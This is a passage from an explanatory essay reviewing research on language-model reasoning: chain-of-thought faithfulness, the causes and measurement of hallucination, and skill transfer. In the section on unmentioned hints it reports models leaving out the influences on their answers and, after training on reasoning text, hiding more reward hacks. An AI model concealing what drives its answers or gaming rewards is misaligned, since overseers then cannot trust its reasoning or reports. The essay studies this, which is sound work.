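This measure can also miss steps that the final answer depends on. If a model always multiplies 17 by 23 at a certain point and always gets it right, writing the product doesn't change the probability of the final answer. In a mode that produces longer reasoning, the share of traces with a good chance of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing. That seems too strong, for the same reason. The continuations they counted also contained reasoning, so the figure may only mean that the model can reliably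 solve those problems by writing.

Looking inside the network avoids some of these difficulties. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS while the models were still writing their reasoning. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping the reasoning at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. On hard science questions that need several steps, the saving was at most 30%, and the models seemed to be working towards an answer as they wrote.

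The same study found that exclamations like "aha", and places where a model backtracks, occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probes detected a large shift in the model's leaning. The "aha moment" that Kambhampati's group dismisses is therefore some evidence of a real change, at least in these two models. The study compared whole traces, so it doesn't show that each "aha" comes at the moment of the shift.

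### Hints that models don't mention

A trace can include steps that affect the answer and still leave out something important. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and another was invented metadata that listed the answer. If a model got a question right only with the hint, it had presumably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned doing so. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

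The rate varies widely with the model and the hint. Young ran similar tests on 12 open reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a different set of cues and reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training therefore seems to have improved this kind of faithfulness, but readers still can't assume that a trace lists everything that influenced the answer. Explanations given after the answer can fail in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method.

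The usual training does little to prevent such omissions. Reinforcement learning typically rewards the answer, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts it encourages faithful traces at all. Training on the written reasoning itself can make omissions more common. In one small run of this kind, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Reward hacks are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

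### When a model can't do without the text

The hints in Anthropic's tests were very easy to use. A model can understand that a professor prefers A without writing anything, so the hint can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that take some working out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in ten out of ten attempts and whose answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess. It then added one of 131 clues. One was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase, plus 4,002.

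For some clues, a model had at most a 1% chance of finding the answer without writing out its reasoning. METR collected 21,272 chains of thought in which models used such clues. Only three plausibly left out both the working and any mention of the clue.

This is strong evidence that traces are informative when a model needs them, but METR's standard was fairly relaxed. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model could write that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, add 7 and answer 23. METR would accept this because the trace contains all the working, although its account of where the working came from is false. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they didn't do so reliably, even when the clues were complex. Models also tended to ignore the clues, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make them use one, and this may have made them more open about using it.

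The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down also changes. METR measured this by asking for an immediate answer, but DeepSeek V3 solved twice as many chains of equations when it could write dots before answering. Such a model might work out a moderately hard clue while writing about something else. Dots help little with long calculations in which each step depends on the last, so the written reasoning for those should remain informative for longer.

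These results also limit an argument Kambhampati made to Quanta Magazine. He said he sees no reason for a model to describe its steps before giving a solution, because describing them is much harder than guessing the solution. That is plausible for easy questions, and it fits what Boppana and colleagues found on recall. But a model can't guess the answer to a problem it solves less than 1% of the time without writing, so the text is part of how it finds the answer.

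Sébastien Bubeck makes a much stronger claim in the other direction. When Quanta Magazine asked whether OpenAI's model had used outside software to prove its result on the unit distance problem, he replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could read the chain of thought, which he said OpenAI had released. OpenAI had published only a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another of the company's models. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. Outsiders therefore can't test Bubeck's claim with the methods described here, which all require the original text or the network itself.

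Even if the claim is true, it doesn't make the trace a reliable record. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position. A model that reasoned like a human might also give explanations that leave out what influenced its choice.

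### Auditing the product and auditing the process

A chain of thought can be audited as a *product*, which means checking what is written without knowing how it was produced. If every step is valid and the conclusion follows, a reader can accept the conclusion even if the model reached it another way. Similarly, someone who multiplies 17 by 23 and gets 391 knows that 391 isn't prime, whether the factors came from a calculation, a professor or a lucky guess. This kind of audit works for anything that contains enough information to be checked by itself, such as a proof, and some proofs are so explicit that a computer can check them.

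Auditing the *process* means finding out what led the model to its answer, which takes more than reading the text. Someone has to change a step, generate new continuations or examine the network's internal vectors. For example, mathematicians can use OpenAI's summary of the unit distance proof to follow the ideas and check the argument, but they can't use it to judge which steps changed the course of the model's reasoning or how much the model relied on proofs it had seen in training.

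For many purposes a correct answer is enough, even if nobody knows how the model reached it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody knows exactly what statistical associations it relies on. She also wants models to get "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust them where answers are hard to check. A doctor who asks a model about an unusual patient can't verify the diagnosis with a quick calculation, as one can with a factorisation. But if the reasons the model writes down are the ones that led to its diagnosis, the doctor can at least judge whether they apply to this patient.

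The dispute over generality is also about how models find their answers. A correct proof shows that its theorem is true whether the model used a general procedure or combined pieces of remembered arguments, but those two methods could perform very differently on the next problem. Researchers can investigate which method an open model used, although their tools still miss some of the steps that matter. Outsiders can check the proofs from closed models that have solved famous problems, but only the companies have the records needed to study how the models found them.

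## What hallucination shows

People without access to a company's records can still examine a model's mistakes. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Many people take such answers as proof that a model only continues text, because they think something that really knew or reasoned would notice that it had no answer.

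A fluent but false statement shows that a model can produce text of the right form without having the fact. To find out whether it shows more, we need to work out when hallucinations should occur under each view.

The language view predicts that invented answers will have the right form. Text about birthdays makes it nearly certain that a date comes next, even when nothing in it indicates which one. The coverage view predicts more invented answers where the training text is sparse, in reasoning as well as in facts. The procedure view predicts few errors when the answer follows from rules or from information in the prompt. But no procedure can work out a stranger's birthday, so even a model with excellent procedures would have to guess or decline to answer. All three views therefore predict wrong birthdays for obscure people.

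They differ more over mistakes in inference, and over when a model will output "I don't know". People who write "I don't know" are describing their own ignorance, so a model that only continued their text should output it about things that people tend not to know, whether or not the model can answer correctly.

### Why fitting the text leads to invented facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. The proof isn't trivial, because some models never make errors, such as one that always writes "I don't know". The researchers had to show that a model can't both behave like this and fit its training text well.

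They start by dividing all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then they imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

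err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it gets wrong. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training text.

A model can make two kinds of mistake on the test, and both lead to errors in generation. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true one, it gives that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to false statements because there are so many more of them.

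Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, and the model has no information about it. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It classifies all the false items correctly and all the true ones incorrectly, so err_iiv is one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

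A model that always writes "I don't know" escapes the bound because it gives all its probability to a sentence that makes up little of the training text, which makes its δ large. But pretraining reduces δ. If the statements a model accepts make up 40% of the text and the model gives them only 30%, it can lower its loss by raising their probability. A pretrained model will therefore write "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, which may be much less often than it should.

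For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues could estimate a model's error rate from its training text. Suppose a fifth of all mentions of birthdays are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we removed one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest didn't include that person. So if we collected one more mention, there would be about a 20% chance that it concerned someone new. The model can only guess a new person's birthday, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate should be at least about 20%. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many the model has never seen, and the model may get those ones right.

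The 20% is an approximation for very large datasets. The full theorem subtracts several terms, including

(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

where N is the number of training examples. With a million mentions and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%, and with 100 million it is 18%. The fifth is also a share of mentions, not of people. If 500 people have one mention each and 500 have four, the single mentions are a fifth of the total but cover half the people. A user who asked about everyone equally often would see more errors than the theorem implies.

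Consistent with the theory, models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text mentions each one many times, and they rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns. The theory fits invented references less well, because models often make up citations even though authors and publishers mention most papers repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Their suggestion is close to Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval.

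The proof covers any learner that fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts one token at a time. Such a learner could have learned perfect procedures for arithmetic and logic, so a wrong birthday is not evidence that a model lacks them.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training often teaches a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer. But Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

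Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p expects to gain p − L(1 − p) by answering, and it gets zero for declining. Answering pays when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 points and to 90% with a penalty of 9 points.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows can be calculated from the first three.

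| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

On plain accuracy, o4-mini wins, though it is wrong about three times as often. Any penalty above about 0.04 points would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects which methods look worthwhile. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and the researchers scored the answers by that rule, the same method improved every model's score.

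The models also adjusted to the stakes by themselves. With a penalty of 1 for errors, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. But with stated penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking, so they would have done better never answering. They had some ability to predict when they would be right, but they were far too confident.

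These experiments show that current scoring favours guessing, but not how many hallucinations would disappear if the scoring changed, because nobody in the study trained a model under the new rules.

### When a wrong inference comes from learning

Models also make false statements by drawing conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens when a model learns new facts. They invented a list of people and divided them into five groups, each with its own pair of facts. For example, everyone in one group might live in Paris and speak French. The researchers fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on the first fact for everyone but the second fact for only 20% of each group. Then they checked whether the models would infer the second fact for the other 80%.

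In one version, the two facts were really connected, since people in Paris do tend to speak French. In the other four, the connection was arbitrary; for example, people who lived in a certain place might all program in Java, or people in Paris might all speak Japanese. The researchers ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded the average rank of the answer that fitted the group, with 0 as the top rank.

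| Connection | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

With five possible first facts and five possible second facts, a random ranking would average 4.5. For example, a model that knew only that the answer had to be a language would average 2. In 17 of the 20 tests with arbitrary connections, the average was below 2, so the models had usually learned the connection to some extent. They could learn it from as few as four people per group. This didn't always work, and the two worst scores both came from Qwen-2-7B.

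Huang and colleagues conclude that generalisation and hallucination come from the same mechanism, which associates facts that occur together whether or not one explains the other. They also found it in a network with a single attention layer, and their analysis of that network suggests why it happens. Put two people in the rows of a table and two facts in the columns, with a 1 where training has established the fact:

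| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

They show that training this network favours weights with a small *nuclear norm*, a measure of size that tends to be low when the rows of a table are similar. For this table, the norm is √5, or about 2.24, if the missing entry is 0, and exactly 2 if it is 1. Filling the gap with 1 gives the smallest possible norm, so the network infers that Raul codes in Java. It would fill in "speaks French" the same way, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean.

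"Hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for this, because in the data these models were trained on, everyone in the group whose programming language was known used Java, and a person with no other information might make the same guess. The comparison with real languages is also not quite fair, because the models had already learned from pretraining that Parisians speak French. The average rank also doesn't measure how often the models make false statements.

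Still, this experiment is the most relevant to the question of generality. If models only repeated stored text, they could not produce an answer about Raul's programming language. They get it wrong by extending a pattern to a new case, which they must also do to answer new questions correctly. Some hallucinations are therefore a sign of generalisation, though a crude kind that doesn't distinguish causes from coincidences.

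### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers studied *features*, patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features makes the model reply that it lacks the information, and this group is active by default. When a question mentions someone familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal.

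Claude refused to answer about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. But when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it consistently claimed that Batkin played chess. Weakening those features in the question about Jordan sometimes made its answer sound uncertain. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the network's normal activity, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

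The refusals seem to come from post-training. When the researchers gave the model a plain sentence to continue instead of a chat, it wrote that Batkin played pickleball.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the language view. Claude's "I don't know" depended on which names Claude itself had learned about, not just on how often people write those words. Similar features may be common. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that Ferrando and colleagues found them in a small Google model, though they tested it only in English.

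But recognising a name is different from knowing the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. The "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had recognised the name and picked a plausible paper from the right field. People make a similar mistake when a familiar name on a quiz makes them sure they know the answer.

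### Is hallucination built into the architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that the transformer itself causes hallucination. They write that a transformer has to produce another token and has "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain". They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things through time, mood and practical concern. In a transformer, they argue, words relate only to other words, so the model makes its text coherent whether or not it is true. They accept that further training and search tools can hide the problem, but hold that these can never remove it.

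A transformer must produce a token, as they say, but it can produce the tokens for "I don't know". GPT-5-thinking-mini wrote something like that in response to 52% of the SimpleQA questions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the refusal comes from features within the network, so it is not always a filter added from outside. Part of their explanation is that developers reward complete answers and penalise refusals in training, which developers can change without changing the architecture.

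Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. But such a program has almost no breadth, so the example leaves open whether a broad model could also avoid hallucinating.

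Recent results are more informative. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its *hallucination rate* is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its answers. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions have changed since then, but that could hardly explain such a large drop. If both Gemini models are transformers, the architecture can't be why the earlier rate was so high.

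A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI similarly notes that a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

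The benchmark therefore also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, although the current version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or gets only partly right the other 9%. So despite having the best net score, it has a hallucination rate of about 57%, meaning that it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon rarely does this. How often a model guesses seems to depend much more on how its developers train it than on how much it knows.

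### Failures of fact and failures of inference

A wrong answer can come from a missing fact or from a failure to use the facts available. One way to tell them apart is to put the missing information in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it lacked a fact. If it still answers incorrectly, the problem is how it uses the information.

When a model gets a birthday or an obscure acronym wrong, the cause is usually a missing fact. Any learner that hasn't seen the fact must guess or decline, so these errors are almost no evidence about whether the model has general procedures. This agrees with the influence study by Ruis and colleagues, in which documents containing the answer mattered more for factual questions than for reasoning questions.

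Counting the letters in a word is different, because the word is in the prompt. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contained two or three Ds. Kalai and colleagues put this down partly to tokens, since the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and never sees the separate letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out one letter at a time and correctly counted one D. The error showed a limit in how V3 handled the problem, and R1 overcame it with a written procedure. (A model can also invent the steps it writes, so a right answer isn't proof that it followed them.)

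Ackermann and Emanuilov describe a case that falls between the two. A model that is told Aristotle learned about the planets from Galileo, and asked how this influenced him, may write a fluent explanation, even though it can often give the right dates for both men when asked directly. It has the facts but doesn't use them to reject the question. Ackermann and Emanuilov take this as a sign that the model has no real grasp of time. But people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", even though they know that the story is about Noah.

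Failures like these are better evidence about generality than wrong birthdays are. As with reworded questions, it matters whether the failures occur mainly on unusual problems or mainly on problems with more steps. Hallucination rates on factual benchmarks can't distinguish these two cases, and a lower rate doesn't establish generality. MiniCPM5-1B got the lowest rate by declining to answer questions, which requires no ability to answer them.

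## Does skill in one task carry over to others?

If a model has learned a general procedure and not a stock of separate ones, practice at one task should improve its results at others that need the same procedure. Transfer from task A to task B is

score on B after training on A − score on B without training on A

where both scores come from the same starting model and the same test. If the difference is negative, training on A has damaged the skill at B, which researchers call *forgetting*.

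Suppose a model solves 50% of algebra problems and 40% of logic puzzles in a test. After training on algebra, it solves 80% of the problems and 46% of the puzzles, so the transfer to puzzles is 6 points. Some of those points may come from a change in how the model presents its answers. It may have been putting them in the middle of a paragraph, where the scoring program missed them, until the algebra training taught it to put them last. To check, an experimenter could train a second copy of the original model on something trivial, such as copying out numbers, with the same answer format. If that copy solves 45% of the puzzles, only 1 of the 6 points comes from algebra.

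### Correlated benchmark scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single *general factor* accounts for much of this, and researchers have since looked for one in language models. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the scores better than one.

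Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses only one. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is roughly

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's general capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A single number per model thus has to account for its results in mathematics, programming and everything else. It does this well enough to be useful for tracking progress, which would be surprising if the abilities varied independently.

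One explanation is that models have a shared ability that helps with all these tasks. Another is that companies improve everything at once. Suppose three companies spend 1, 2 and 3 million dollars on mathematics data and the same amounts on programming data, and each million adds 20 points to the relevant score. The two scores would correlate perfectly, even if every model were two separate networks that shared nothing, like the model Chemla and Nefdt describe. In such models, spending more on mathematics alone would not change the programming score.

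Some evidence suggests that companies' priorities matter. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in the scores and found one on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, being better at working as agents and worse at vision and mathematics than expected from their general level. This doesn't rule out a shared ability as well. Correlations across existing models can't separate the two explanations, because no one varied the training for one skill while holding the rest fixed.

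### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran an experiment of the right kind. They trained copies of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems only and tested them on other subjects. One copy had *supervised fine-tuning*, which here means next-token prediction on solutions that a larger Qwen model had written. Another had reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. These are some of the results, in percent:

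| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting hallucinations) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

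The two copies learned about the same amount of mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning became better at programming, and the other became much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern among more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The published models also differed in data and size, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

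Answer format probably explains the most dramatic numbers. The standard ACPBench has yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so guessing should score well above 10.7%. The original model had no training as an assistant, and it may have failed to give its answers in a form that the scoring program recognised. HaluEval normally asks for a yes or a no, so misjudging the texts is very unlikely to explain a score as low as 2.3%.

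This matters for the summary measure that Huan and colleagues use, the *Transferability Index*. It divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

TI = 100 × (average gain elsewhere) / (average gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, so a very low starting score inflates it. ACPBench accounts for about 87% of the reinforcement-learning copy's gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. Applying the formula to the published scores gives supervised fine-tuning 86 and reinforcement learning 84 on these tests, although the paper prints 68.6 and 79.6. On the three tests other than ACPBench, the average score rises by 9.5 points with reinforcement learning and 0.9 with supervised fine-tuning. The conclusion still holds, but the raw scores support it better than the index does.

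Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of text that the model already writes, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's text. On mathematics, their measure of change in the network's internal vectors was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for supervised fine-tuning. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the figures were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the reinforcement learning copy gained 7.5 points on those tasks and the fine-tuned copy lost 24.6. A smaller overall change therefore can't be the whole reason. It would also explain only why programming didn't get worse, not why it improved.

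### One procedure in three forms

Mathematics and programming differ in many ways, so it is hard to say what carried over from one to the other. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, kept the procedure the same and changed only how they presented it. Their problems ask for the shortest time in which someone can finish a job when some steps can overlap. If boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 8 but can't start until both are done, the answer is 18 minutes, because the chopping can happen while the water boils. The procedure is to find the chain of dependent steps that takes longest.

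They wrote each problem as ordinary prose, as a graph (a list of which step leads to which) and as a Python program with its input. Then they trained small models on one form and tested them on all three, which is a harder test than rewording a question within a task. Models became good at the form they practised, but training on graphs or code didn't reliably help with prose under any of the four training methods. After training on graphs, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model given a prose problem added up all the times, which would give 23 in the kitchen example.

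The graph training had still taught it something useful. Lin and colleagues gave models the same number of reinforcement-learning steps in different orders and tested them on prose:

| Training | Accuracy on prose |
|---|---|
| Graphs, then prose | 78.2% |
| Prose only | 69.8% |
| Prose, then graphs | 43.1% |

When the model trained on graphs first, half as much prose practice produced a better result. So skill can carry over as faster learning even when it doesn't improve performance on the new task straight away, much as practice with brackets made it easier for networks to learn recall. The definition at the start of this section would not count this, because it involves testing the model before it has practised B. The benefit also depended on how well the model had learned the first form. The model learned slowly from code, and starting with code left it worse at prose (38.2%) than training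 on prose alone (53.8%), even though the prose-only training had half as many steps.

Lin and colleagues describe successful transfer as *analogy*, in which a model maps the structure of a familiar problem onto a new one. They found that accuracy on a test problem correlated more with how similar the closest training problems were than with how many roughly similar ones there were. But the differences are tiny (0.265 against 0.245 after the two-stage training), and each figure is the best of about ten versions of the measure. Close training examples would also help under Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval. That account would have to count problems as close when their steps depend on each other in the same way, since graphs and prose share almost no wording.

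### Single steps and whole tasks

Most useful tasks combine several skills, and it would be convenient if developers could train each one separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using data structures, the standard ways in which programs organise information. The simplest is a list. Starting from [1, 2, 3] and counting positions from zero, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3], then delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

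Some models practised only single operations and others practised sequences of them. Practising sequences improved performance on both. Practising single operations improved performance on those but helped little with sequences, and hardly at all when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions. The gap was widest on a task where the model had to split a list repeatedly, process the parts and merge the results. All the models did the single steps almost perfectly, but those trained only on single steps got nearly every complete long problem wrong.

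Part of this is just the accumulation of errors. He and colleagues prove that

P(failure on the sequence) ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single operations. C measures how poorly single-operation practice covers the situations that arise within a sequence, and for a sequence of T steps that a model can get through it is at least T. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the best possible guarantee is a failure rate of at most 20%. If some situation arises five times as often in sequences as in practice, C is at least 100 and the guarantee is worthless. In the other direction there is no such accumulation, because a model that usually completes whole sequences must usually get the first step right.

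The bound describes what single-step practice fails to guarantee, and the experiments show that this failure happens. The comparison slightly favours the models trained on sequences. Both groups had the same number of training steps, but each sequence contained five to ten operations, so those models practised more operations. This extra practice can't explain the result on the splitting and merging task, where performance on single steps was already nearly perfect.

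Skill carried over much less to tasks that needed an operation the model hadn't practised. He and colleagues trained a model to build *binary search trees*, which sort numbers by placing smaller ones to the left of each item and larger ones to the right. They then tested it on *KD-trees*, which sort points on a plane by splitting them along one coordinate at a time. The training raised accuracy on KD-trees only slightly, whereas training on KD-trees directly raised it a lot. The gain was also modest when they rewrote the original tree problem as a story about patients booking clinic appointments, which the model first had to recognise as a tree problem.

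If models need to practise combinations of skills separately, the coverage view has a problem, because no training set can include them all. A hundred skills can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and more than 75 million groups of five. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that single skills are common in training text while complex combinations are rare. They fine-tuned a model on 4,000 instructions that each needed one skill, then added 500 that each needed two. Its score on WildBench, a set of difficult user requests on which scores can be negative, rose from −22.75 to 23.91.

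A small sample of pairs may therefore teach a model something about combining skills in general. But another model generated the added examples, and they may have taught the format and style of a good answer as well as how to combine skills. A fairer comparison would add 500 single-skill examples made the same way.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Skill in mathematics carried over to programming better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may have taught the Qwen model something new that both subjects need, or it may have made the model use more reliably what it had already learned for both in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

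Their measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of solving a given problem in one attempt is p, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here is an imaginary test with two problems:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 | 5% | 0% |
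| pass@1 | 5% | 45% |
| pass@128 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate in a single attempt, but there is a problem it can no longer solve at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version within 128 attempts. The original models also already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. When a model learned instead from a stronger model's solutions, it did solve problems that it could not solve before.

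Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it got right. Excluding one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution for 5 of 6 problems. The result also held for programming tasks, where passing a whole set of tests by luck is much harder.

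Two other studies fit their account. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models how the average reward R grows during reinforcement learning:

dR/dt = κη σ_R

κη is a constant for the training method, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward across several attempts at the same prompt. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, σ_R equals √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time and zero for one it never solves. On this equation, training has nothing to work with unless the model sometimes succeeds already. Its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains in 318 training runs. Those gains are in the rewards used for training, however, and some of the rewards concerned matters of style, so the result says little about new kinds of problem.

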